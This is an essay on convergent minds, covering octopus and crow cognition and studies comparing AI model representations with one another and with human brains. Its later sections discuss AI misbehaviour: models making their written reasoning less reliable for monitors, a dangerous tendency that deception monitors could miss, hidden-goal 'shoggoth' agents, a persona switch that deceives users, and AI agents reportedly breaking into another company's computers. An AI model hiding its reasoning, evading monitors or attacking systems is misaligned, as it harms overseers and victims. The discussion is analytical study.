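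The octopus brain seems to control its body differently from ours. A human brain contains maps of the body, with particular areas for parts such as the hand and the lips. When researchers stimulated the highest motor centres of an octopus, several arms moved in the same way, and the researchers could not make one particular arm move. Yet octopuses have some sense of which arms are theirs. Sumire Kawashima and colleagues hid an octopus's arm behind a partition and left a fake one in view. Scientific American reports that octopuses, like humans and mice, fell for the illusion that the fake limb was their own.

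### An octopus and a mirror

Octopuses can also solve at least one problem that researchers had previously seen only vertebrates solve. In *Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward*, Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026) placed three octopuses one at a time in a chamber facing a mirror. The researchers projected a moving image of a crab onto the left or right of the wall behind the chamber, where the octopus could see it only as a reflection. To earn a real crab, the octopus had to turn away from the reflection and go to the correct side of the back wall.

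The octopuses chose correctly in 22 of 30 trials, or 73%. In 59% of the correct trials, they climbed over the side of the chamber, leaving the visible crab to reach a place they couldn't yet see. This suggests that they combined what the mirror showed with some knowledge of the tank's layout. They may instead have learned a simple rule linking a position in the mirror to a place in the tank, which Kieseler and colleagues say their experiment can't definitively rule out. The experiment also tested only three animals, and one of them went to the right in seven of its eight trials.

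Like mammals, octopuses have camera-like eyes, a map of visual space in the brain, and neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. The rest of their visual system is so unlike ours that the neuroscientist Cristopher Niell told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, "We just have no idea of how it functions." Some octopus brain areas also strengthen the connections between neurons, much as mammal brains are thought to do when forming memories, but they use different molecules.

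### Crows without a layered cortex

In mammals, reasoning depends heavily on the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons on the outside of the brain. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, yet ravens plan ahead, crows count and use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts how anatomists a century ago wrongly inferred from the structure of bird brains that most bird behavior is reflex. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

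Andreas Nieder and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a crow's brain also shows signs of awareness. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), they trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a mark so faint that the birds sometimes missed it. After a short delay, a cue showed the crow which response meant "yes" on that trial. The crow couldn't prepare the right movement during the delay, so any brain activity in that period was unlikely to reflect a plan to move.

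The team recorded single neurons in a region that functions like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Some neurons responded about 225 milliseconds after the mark appeared and tracked how strong it was. Between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds, activity instead tracked what the crow was going to report. The same faint mark produced different activity depending on whether the crow later reported or missed it, and the activity that preceded a report also appeared when the crow reported a mark that wasn't there. In *The conscious crow*, Güntürkün (2021) takes this to imply that birds can carry out the computations behind consciousness in similar ways to primates.

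*Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024) objects that the neurons predicted the crows' decision about whether a mark was there, and that this decision was not a report of an experience. A smoke alarm also has an internal state that predicts whether it will sound, even when the alarm is false, and nobody thinks it experiences smoke. The objection is sound, although it applies equally to monkeys, which can't describe their experiences either. The experiment is good evidence that a brain without a layered cortex can produce the kind of activity that many researchers associate with awareness in primates. It can't show whether crows feel anything, or whether what they feel is like what we feel.

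The bird evidence does not favour any particular theory of consciousness either. *Conscious birds* (2025), by Gianmarco Maldarelli and Güntürkün, compares bird brains with three leading theories, and *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025) reports that the data so far fit all three. The evidence that birds are self-aware is weaker, and few birds have passed the usual mirror test of self-recognition.

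### Similar circuits built in different ways

Crows could owe their intelligence to the ancestor they share with us. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that circuits in a part of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge closely resembled those in the mammalian neocortex, and he concluded that both came from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different places in the embryo, and he concluded that they had evolved separately.

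Three studies in the journal *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025), compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, some neurons receive sensory signals, others combine them, and others send the results to the rest of the brain. The team injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then checked where the marked cells ended up.

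In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive signals from the senses form first. In the mouse's neocortex, several other kinds form before them, and neurons that combine signals form last. The ridge and the neocortex also grow from different parts of the embryo's brain. In mammals, the part that produces the chick's ridge mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. Gene activity had diverged widely in the neurons that excite others but had stayed much the same in those that inhibit others.

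A study by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues also found similar circuits made from different types of cell. The remaining study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. Birds and mammals therefore appear to have evolved similar circuits separately, using some of the same inherited parts.

This conclusion assumes, as Rueda-Alaña and colleagues state, that circuits inherited from a common ancestor should still develop in the same way. But development can change over 320 million years even when its end product does not, and some biologists compare the gene activity of adult cells instead. Experts still disagree about the result. Maria Tosches, who studies how vertebrate brains develop, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles had been right, while Güntürkün thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better.

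### Whether minds like ours would evolve again

These cases bear on an old dispute about how much of evolution is accident. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould discussed the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old. Many of its animals had body plans that have since disappeared. Gould thought an observer at the time could not have predicted which lines would survive. He argued that if we could rerun the history of life from that point, small early differences would lead to quite different animals, and almost certainly not to humans.

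Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist who had worked on the same fossils, reached the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected many cases of convergence, in which separate lines evolve the same feature. Birds, bats and insects all evolved wings, and octopuses and vertebrates both evolved camera-like eyes. He argued that the problems animals face have only a few good solutions. The survival of any one line might be luck, but he thought that some line would eventually have evolved each solution, and that something like a human mind was inevitable.

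Both may be partly right, because Gould's argument is mainly about which species exist, while Conway Morris's is about which features exist. A long list of convergences also has a weakness, since it leaves out the features that evolved only once. An elephant's trunk, for example, is very useful, but very few animals have anything like it.

In *Contingency and convergence* (2020), the philosopher Rachell Powell tries to settle which features of minds belong on the list. Powell argues that a feature that evolved separately in two lines counts against Gould only if it did not depend on machinery both had inherited. If two bird species separately evolve longer beaks, for example, this shows little about what would happen in a world without birds. By this standard, Powell thinks minds able to perceive a world of objects have evolved at least three times, in vertebrates, in arthropods such as bees,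 and in octopuses and their relatives. Powell thinks cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what the last one learned, is an accident and probably rare, including on other planets.

Evidence from octopuses supports the first part of this better than evidence from birds, because birds' circuits contain more inherited parts. But simple learning may not have evolved separately. Box jellyfish have no brain but can learn to judge distances and avoid obstacles. In The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, one researcher calls learning an intrinsic property of nervous systems. If so, crows and octopuses may both have inherited the ability to learn from very simple ancestors.

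Several demanding abilities seem to have evolved more than once, including using tools, solving unfamiliar problems and passing up a small reward now for a better one later. Birds and octopuses lack the layered cortex found in mammals, and neither birds nor mammals leave as much control to their limbs as octopuses do. Animals can evidently have similar abilities with quite different brains.

Only humans have grammatical language and the kind of culture that leads to writing and science, although some animals pass on simpler traditions. These abilities give humanity its power over the planet, and so over its own long-term future. We can't tell from a single case whether such abilities are extremely improbable, or fairly likely but slow to evolve, with humans simply the first to acquire them.

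### Limits of the evidence from animals

If only half of all possible kinds of intelligent animal had a particular feature, three unrelated groups would still all have it one time in eight by chance. Even a feature found in every intelligent animal we know of might therefore be unnecessary for intelligence, especially since the groups we know are not completely unrelated.

Humans, crows and octopuses all have DNA and neurons and share some chemical signals, such as dopamine, so comparing them can't show whether a mind needs any of these things. Their differences are more informative. The octopus alone shows that an animal can be clever without a cortex. The animals we know of therefore set only a minimum for how different minds can be.

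These animals are also a poor guide to the goals a mind might have. All of them descend from animals that found food, avoided injury and reproduced, so it is not surprising that an octopus and a crow both want to eat and escape danger. An artificial mind need not want either. Its developers might train it to write software or to keep people talking, and it could pursue those aims without any equivalent of hunger. A language model has no body to feed or young to protect, but unlike an octopus, it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

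## Experiments that compare AI models with human minds

Language models may have learned human concepts from human writing, or only how to produce human-sounding text. Researchers can study this more closely than they can study anything in an octopus, because they can record every number inside a model, repeat the same input as often as they like, and change one part of the calculation to see what difference it makes.

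When a language model processes a word, each of its layers (the successive stages of its calculation) produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The list contains a representation if something in it tracks a feature of the world and helps to produce the model's behaviour. These lists are hard to compare with anything else, because the 300th number in one model's list does not correspond to the 300th in another's, and a human brain has no such list.

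### How to compare two systems

To compare an AI model with a person, researchers show both the same items, measure how far apart each pair of items is within each system, and check whether pairs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. For the model, they calculate the distance between the lists of numbers that represent the two items. For the person, they can use brain recordings or ask the person how similar the two items seem.

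Suppose that systems A and B both process the words *cow*, *horse*, *plough*, *cart* and *piano*. Five words make ten pairs, with these invented distances:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| cow, horse | 1 | 2 |
| plough, cart | 2 | 1 |
| horse, plough | 5 | 18 |
| cow, plough | 6 | 20 |
| horse, cart | 7 | 17 |
| cow, cart | 8 | 19 |
| cart, piano | 12 | 3 |
| plough, piano | 14 | 4 |
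| horse, piano | 19 | 14 |
| cow, piano | 20 | 16 |

System A keeps the four farm words together and puts the piano far away. System B separates animals from objects, so it puts the piano close to the cart and the plough.

Yet both systems give every word the same nearest neighbour. The cow and the horse are nearest to each other, as are the plough and the cart, and the piano is nearest to the cart. Two unrelated systems would agree on about one word in four, because each word has four possible nearest neighbours.

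We get a different answer if we rank all ten pairs from closest to furthest in each system and correlate the two rankings. The correlation is only 0.15, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relation. For example, the horse and the plough are the third-closest pair in A but the eighth-closest in B.

Whether two systems represent things in the same way can have opposite correct answers, depending on whether the comparison measures overall structure or agreement between close neighbours. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) simulated twenty points in five groups. When they shuffled the points within each group but left the groups where they were, the overall correlation was still 0.93, but their measure of agreement between close neighbours was −0.16.

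### Whether growing models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's idea that what we see is only a shadow of a deeper reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that pictures, texts and sounds are all partial views of one world, and that as neural networks grow and improve, they come to represent that world in the same way, whatever kind of data they learned from.

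Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models. They gave many pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checked whether each item had the same near neighbours in both models' representations. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable. The researchers suggested three causes. Each additional task rules out some representations that would have been good enough for the earlier tasks. Larger networks are more likely to find a representation that suits all the tasks, and networks of any size tend to settle on simple solutions.

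If this hypothesis is right and also applies to brains, a very capable AI system might acquire concepts much like ours simply because it has to deal with the same world. Systems with radically different concepts would mostly be weak. The hypothesis does not cover goals, and two people who understand the world in the same way can still want opposite things.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models score as more similar partly by chance. Both the width and the depth of a model contribute to this effect.

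Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, compares two systems' complete tables of similarities between items. Ideally, two unrelated systems would score zero, but Gröger and colleagues show that their score grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the layer's width (how many numbers it produces for each item) and *n* is the number of items. When each item has thousands of numbers and there are only about a thousand items, some patterns match by accident. In the comparisons Gröger and colleagues re-examined, *d*/*n* went as high as 8.

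Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. With more pairs to choose from, the deeper models will usually have a higher best score by chance alone.

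To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items, pairing each picture with a random caption, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find what scores chance alone can produce. They set a threshold that chance scores should exceed no more than 5% of the time and count any score below it as zero. They rescale higher scores so that a perfect match still scores 1. If the threshold is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

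They applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For another overall measure, which rotates one arrangement of items to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

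The measure based on near neighbours hardly changed. It counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Chance affects this measure much less, because two unrelated models would share only about 1% of neighbours (10 in 1,023), however wide the models were. Further tests showed that the models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but did not agree on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker version of the hypothesis, named after Plato's pupil Aristotle, in which models converge on which items are near each other.

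A strong trend can coexist with weak agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model shared, using 15 pairs of models. The typical pair shared about 9% with 256 pictures but less than 1% with 16,384, partly because finding the ten closest pictures is a much finer test in the larger set. By chance, two models would share 4% in the small set and 0.06% in the large one, so the overlap fell in absolute terms but rose from about twice the chance level to about fourteen times. The models clearly have something in common, but they disagree about most of an item's closest neighbours.

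### Why the results seem to conflict

In October 2026, Wu and Khosla published a comparison of 16 language models, in pairs, using sentences from the web. The models agreed more about the distances between sentences overall than about the distances between close neighbours, which looks like the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found. The correlation between two models' distances was about 0.10 for the nearest 0.5% of sentences, 0.31 for the nearest 20%, and about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences.

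Wu and Khosla point out that the two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement increases as models become more capable. Wu and Khosla asked whether two given models agree more at large or small distances. Agreement can be higher at one distance than at another and still increase more slowly there as models become more capable.

The two teams also measured different things at close range. Gröger and colleagues counted shared neighbours, while Wu and Khosla compared the order of the distances. Two models might agree that the cow's nearest neighbours are the horse, the sheep and the goat, but disagree about which of the three is nearest. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that distances between neighbours do not match. We should also expect some of the drop at close range with any correlation, because small distances differ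 so little that slight noise can change their order.

Shi and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, offer a more general explanation. They rank the tests by strictness. The strictest requires two models to agree on every distance, a weaker one requires only the same order of distances, and a still weaker one requires only the same neighbours. Models that pass a strict test exactly also pass the weaker ones, but models can pass a weaker test and fail a stricter one. Shi and colleagues think Huh and colleagues made a claim that needs the strictest test but supported it with evidence from one of the weakest.

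They also think that the correction may have removed some of the overall trend. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends on the layers most prone to accidental matches, and in some families of models such matches become more likely in those layers as the models grow. In one family, the correction changed the trend between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

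That seems right, although their own evidence for the overall trend is fragile. In one model family, a different standard way of preparing the numbers changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00. Two of the four families had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. We also can't assume that either team's results hold for current systems, since many of the language models compared date from 2022 and 2023.

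Wu and Khosla tested whether models agree about meaning by giving one model a sentence and the other an altered version. A paraphrase barely reduced the correlation between the models, from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words cut it to 0.22. Changing what a sentence asserts, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. But swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. When both models received lists of invented words, the correlation was still 0.31. Some of the agreement must therefore come from something other than meaning, perhaps the way the models process spelling or the length of the text.

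### Comparing models with human brains

Two AI models could converge on the same concepts even if humans don't share them. To find out whether the models' concepts resemble human ones, researchers have to compare the models with people.

Researchers usually give a model and a person in a brain scanner the same story or picture. They then fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, and test it on stories or pictures left out of the fitting. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-scan studies published between 2023 and 2025, 22 of which used some form of this method. In most of the studies that examined model size, larger models predicted brain activity better.

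One study in the review, by Lin and colleagues, challenges the idea that larger models predict brain activity better. They compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size. After they allowed for larger models providing more numbers to predict with, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Gröger and colleagues found much the same problem in comparisons between models. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

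The results for vision are stronger. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, used brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. They reduced every vision model to the same number of dimensions so that wide models had no advantage. Scans differ even when the same person sees the same picture twice, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. In some higher visual areas, including one that responds to bodies, the typical model reached about 60% of this limit. Models that were better at recognising new pictures also resembled one another more and predicted the brain scans better.

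We should expect this if good vision requires certain representations. But people took the photographs and chose what to photograph, and vision models usually learn from large collections of such pictures. The models may have converged on how humans look at the world even if there are other good ways to see it.

The weighted-sum method can also make a model seem more like the brain than it is, because the formula can give weight to a few useful numbers out of thousands and none to the rest. A good prediction shows that the model and the brain share some information, but the model might organise it quite differently or contain a great deal that the brain does not.

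*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, June 2026) made a more detailed comparison by separating meaning into ten dimensions. These included perception, movement, space, time, causality, emotion, socialness (how much a word concerns relations between people) and animacy (how much it concerns living things).

The researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by a speaker's brain as the speaker told eight stories in Mandarin, then played the stories to 22 listeners and recorded their brains too. They analysed 766 different nouns and verbs from the stories. Twenty other people and five language models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) rated each word on all ten dimensions.

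Hong and colleagues first used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, which gave an estimate of the part of that activity related to meaning. They then used this estimate to predict the listeners' activity. If it predicted more than the sounds of the speech could, the ratings had captured some of the meaning that passed from speaker to listener.

Ratings from people and from models both passed this test. Larger models generally came closer to the human ratings and the associated patterns of brain activity. The match was incomplete, with the widest gaps in animacy, emotion and socialness. Animacy and emotion were also the only dimensions on which larger models' ratings did not agree significantly better with people's than smaller models' ratings did.

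These are the dimensions on which we might expect a system without a body or a social life to differ from us. People may get some of the meaning of words about pain or friendship from having felt pain or had friends. But the study can't show that this causes the gaps. It used only the models' ratings, so the gaps may come from how developers trained the models to answer questions about feelings, rather than from how the models represent feelings internally. Like the human raters, each model also rated its words one at a time, without the story, and the meaning of a word such as *mother* can vary greatly between stories.

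The sample of models is also a weakness. The newest of the five, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so we can't tell from them whether the gaps in animacy, emotion and socialness have since closed. Hong and colleagues ranked the models by size using outside estimates, because OpenAI has not published the figures. The larger models were also mostly the later ones, so better training could explain the trend as well as size could.

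### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

Comparisons with human ratings can only show how well a model reproduces concepts that people already have. Researchers can use chess to look for concepts that people lack. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether it had learned ideas that human players had missed, and whether people could learn them.

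AlphaZero explores many possible continuations from a position. Schut and colleagues compared continuations it preferred with weaker ones it had also explored, recording the program's internal numbers along each. They then looked for weighted sums of those numbers that were consistently higher in the preferred continuations. Each such sum was a candidate concept, because it marked something that AlphaZero's better plans had in common.

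Most candidates would be useless to a human player, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. The second tested whether the concept was new, by checking whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

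Four of the world's leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would play, then tried new positions. They saw only examples of each concept, without a name or definition. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

Some of the improvement could be luck, since only four players took part, or general practice in guessing what AlphaZero would do. The result is still good evidence that a machine can find useful ideas that experts have not found, and that people can learn at least some of them. It is not evidence that people can learn all of them, because the filter for teachability removed any concept that a weaker program could not learn from examples. The removed concepts may have included the strangest ones.

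The grandmasters also had a great deal in common with AlphaZero to begin with. They knew the rules, wanted to win and could see afterwards whether a plan had worked. A system that discovered new ideas in a field where people have no clear measure of success would be much harder to learn from.

### Concepts that no human could have

In *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that language models may use distinctions that no human concept captures. They call these "xeno-representations", from the Greek word for a stranger. These could be ideas that humans are unable to think, rather than ideas nobody has thought of yet. Researchers might be able to locate, measure and change a pattern that affects what a model does, yet nobody could say what the pattern represents.

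They imagine a pattern that becomes active for a false promise in a conversation, a musical cadence that doesn't end as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. We could describe all four as overturned expectations, but this would only roughly approximate what the model was tracking if the pattern stayed inactive for many others.

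Such a model could still share most of our concepts. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap because the model learned from human text. Davidson's argument against completely untranslatable minds would therefore not rule out such a model.

Part of their case is mathematical. Any way of sorting a model's internal states into two groups is a possible distinction. Suppose there are infinitely many states. Every description that people could write in a given language is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all the descriptions in a numbered list, with the shortest first. We then assign a different state to each description. Now imagine a group that contains state 1 if description 1 leaves it out, and leaves state 1 out if description 1 includes it. We treat state 2 and description 2 in the same way, and so on down the list. The resulting group differs from the one picked out by description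 1, because they disagree about state 1. It differs from the one picked out by description 2 because they disagree about state 2. It therefore differs from every group on the list, and no description in that language picks it out. (We can describe the recipe in words only because we are talking about the list from outside.)

There are more possible distinctions than descriptions, even though both are infinite. Mathematicians call this a difference in cardinality, or size of infinity.

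Real networks have only finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Any way of sorting those states into two groups can therefore be described, but the description may be very long. A toy network of twenty units, each either on or off, has about a million states. There are 2 to the power of about a million ways to sort them into two groups, and most of these have no description much shorter than a list of about a million yes-or-no answers, one for each state.

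Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that any trained model contains a xeno-representation. Almost all the distinctions in the argument are arbitrary divisions that play no part in what the model does. The same argument applies to a thermometer, because the height of its mercury can also take infinitely many values, but this doesn't show that thermometers have concepts beyond human understanding. As with counting arguments about goals, we can infer little about which possibilities training selects from how many there are.

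A trained network is a finite program, and its stored values and the rules for using them completely describe every distinction it draws. Every distinction that models actually use therefore has a finite description. People may still lack a description short and familiar enough to understand, but arguments about infinity don't help decide whether they do.

Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for finding out by experiment:

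- Researchers should be able to find the same internal pattern repeatedly, across a range of different inputs.
- Changing the pattern should change what the model goes on to calculate or do, in a way that is specific and repeatable.
- Attempts to say what the pattern means should give weak or inconsistent answers, even though the pattern itself stays the same.

The second test needs careful controls. Any large change to a network's internal numbers may disrupt its behaviour, so researchers have to compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. They should also find candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because a search through thousands of patterns and effects will turn up some striking coincidences. A correlation is not enough evidence, since Menon and colleagues found that some patterns with an obvious meaning had little effect on what a network calculated.

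The third test is the weakest, because it relies on three methods failing to agree on a label for a pattern. Such a pattern may be a xeno-representation, but it may also be a mixture of several ordinary concepts, or one ordinary concept that nobody has thought of yet. The AlphaZero study shows how the last of these could happen. Its concepts had no names when Schut and colleagues found them, yet four people made progress in learning them from examples. Passing the three tests would show only that nobody understands a pattern now, so anyone who claims that it is beyond human understanding should at least have tried to teach it to someone.

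### What searches for human concepts leave out

So far, researchers looking inside language models have mostly reported familiar concepts, such as truth, refusal, sentiment, places and dates. This might be because models mostly use human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues think the researchers' methods may also be a reason.

To find out whether a model represents truth, researchers commonly train a probe, a simple program that uses the model's internal numbers to tell true sentences from false ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the model contains information about truth. But researchers have to sort the training sentences first, so they can only look for a distinction they already have. Other methods also start with human concepts, either a written description of a trait or a fixed list. Even when a method looks for patterns without labels, researchers tend to count it as successful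 if people can sensibly name what it finds.

These methods can show that a model has a particular human concept, but not what proportion of its concepts are human, because they look only for concepts that people have already labelled. Other methods can search without labels. For instance, a program called TweetyBERT identified notes, syllables and phrases in recordings of canaries, although nobody fully knows what the songs mean.

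Two recent methods translate the model's own activity into words. One, the natural language autoencoder, turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, then tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The quality of the reconstruction shows how much information the description kept. The lost information could include xeno-representations, but also noise and fine detail that would be tedious to write down.

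The other method, the Jacobian Lens, estimates how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect the chance of particular words appearing later in its output. Pierucci and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues used it in 2026 to identify a set of representations that can influence what the model puts into words, which they named "J-space". Gurnee and colleagues compared J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once.

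J-space is only part of the model's internal activity, so there is a good deal the model can't report. The rest isn't necessarily alien. Much of it may be routine, such as keeping track of grammar, just as people can't report how they keep their balance or recognise a face. Some of it may concern familiar things that the model isn't close to mentioning. The comparison with a global workspace is not evidence that the model has experiences, for the same reason that similar activity in a crow's brain did not settle what the crow felt.

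The part of a model's thinking that no one can put into words still matters for safety, because a dangerous tendency might not fit deception, power-seeking or any other category that developers test for. A monitor that checks for signs of deception inside the model could then miss it. Pierucci and colleagues describe this gap as a possibility and have not found an example of it. People would usually recognise the harm more easily than its cause. They can tell that a system has deleted their files, for example, without knowing which internal distinction led it to do so.

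## What deployed AI systems have done, and how human it looks

Researchers have not settled, by looking inside AI models, whether the models think in ways we could never follow. The models' behavior is easier to observe, but it gives mixed evidence of how human they are. AI assistants express frustration and delight, but they also make mistakes that few people would make. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running at OpenAI worked together to break into another company's computers.

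### Pachocki's case for calling AI alien

Pachocki says that developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them, and that they can't fully explain how the systems work. OpenAI's large training runs are therefore experiments, and Pachocki says their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

He infers that we can't assume such a system follows human principles, or extends them to new situations as a person would. A child who learns not to take sweets from a shop will usually work out that taking money from a friend is also wrong. An AI system that earns rewards for good conduct in thousands of situations might learn the principle behind that conduct, or only a rule that fits those situations. Developers can't easily tell which it has learned, because the two lead to different behavior only in situations that nobody has tested.

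For this reason Pachocki separates "goal alignment", or trying to do the task one has been given, from "value alignment", or acting reasonably when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. He also thinks the uncertainty already matters, because a system can be dangerous without matching people at everything.

This argument does not justify calling an AI system "an alien mind." Different processes can produce similar results, as they seem to have done in the brains of birds and mammals, and language models start by learning from human writing. Pachocki gives us reason to be unsure whether an AI system will extend our principles as we would, but not to conclude that it won't. That uncertainty may still be reason enough not to trust a very powerful system.

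Pachocki also worries that people are losing their best way to see how these systems reason. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish it, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide anything. He reports that this written reasoning is becoming less reliable. The models now mix it with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing anything down.

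### Objections to the word "alien"

*The Persona Selection Model*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), contrasts the view that AI assistants are alien with two others. In the first, assistants are shallow programs that match what a user types to patterns in their training data. In the second, they are something like digital humans. People who hold the first view will think assistants are too shallow to call alien, and people who hold the second will think they are too human.

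AI systems can now carry out research projects and break into well-defended computers, so "shallow" is a poor description of them. Those who think they are shallow can still point to some strange errors. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Calling a system that makes such errors an alien intellect may overstate its abilities.

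The phrase "alien intellect" can also easily sound like advertising, since a company that sells AI gains when investors and customers believe its product is a new form of intelligence. Calling AI alien can shift blame too, because people may hold a company less responsible for what an alien does than for a faulty product.

Pachocki's essay gives this suspicion some support. He says that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, and that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. He also says that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and asks for compulsory safety standards, which would restrict OpenAI too. In a commentary on Pachocki, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a different motive. He describes Pachocki as rushing to prevent misunderstandings after a leak about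 the design of OpenAI's models, in case other companies responded by making their own systems harder to monitor. We can't judge whether Pachocki's argument is right from any of these motives.

### A character, or something behind it

Marks and colleagues favour the persona selection model, a version of the digital human view. To predict the next word of a story, a language model has to keep track of what the characters believe and want. Marks and colleagues give the example of Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. By training on a vast amount of text, a language model learns to simulate many characters.

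Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to Marks and colleagues, this training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play. On this view, a user is talking to that character, and we can predict what it will do by asking what it is like. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that many of the characters a model can play are too unstable to count as personas, while the helpful assistant reappears with much the same traits.

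On the rival view, the model itself is an agent with its own goals, and it plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Both critics and supporters of this view call the agent a "shoggoth", after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and picture it wearing a friendly mask. The idea has some support, because networks that learned to play Go from scratch show that training can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to copy.

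Other positions fall in between. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice as a liar, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives its users although neither character lies, so even a simple switch can serve an aim that no character has.

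The two main views differ most clearly about training. If training selects a character, then rewarding a behaviour should make the model more like someone who would behave that way, even in unrelated situations. If there is an agent behind the character, training might teach it almost anything that earns reward. The two views also predict different dangers. Marks and colleagues expect that if an AI system goes wrong, the cause will be ambition, paranoia, resentment or another trait we would recognise, while a hidden agent might want something that no character in any book has wanted.

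Some of what AI assistants say is hard to explain unless the model is playing a character. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning and mentioned its "secret goal", the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded either statement. The paperclips come from well-known stories about AI, and the blazer presumably comes from the way people write about themselves.

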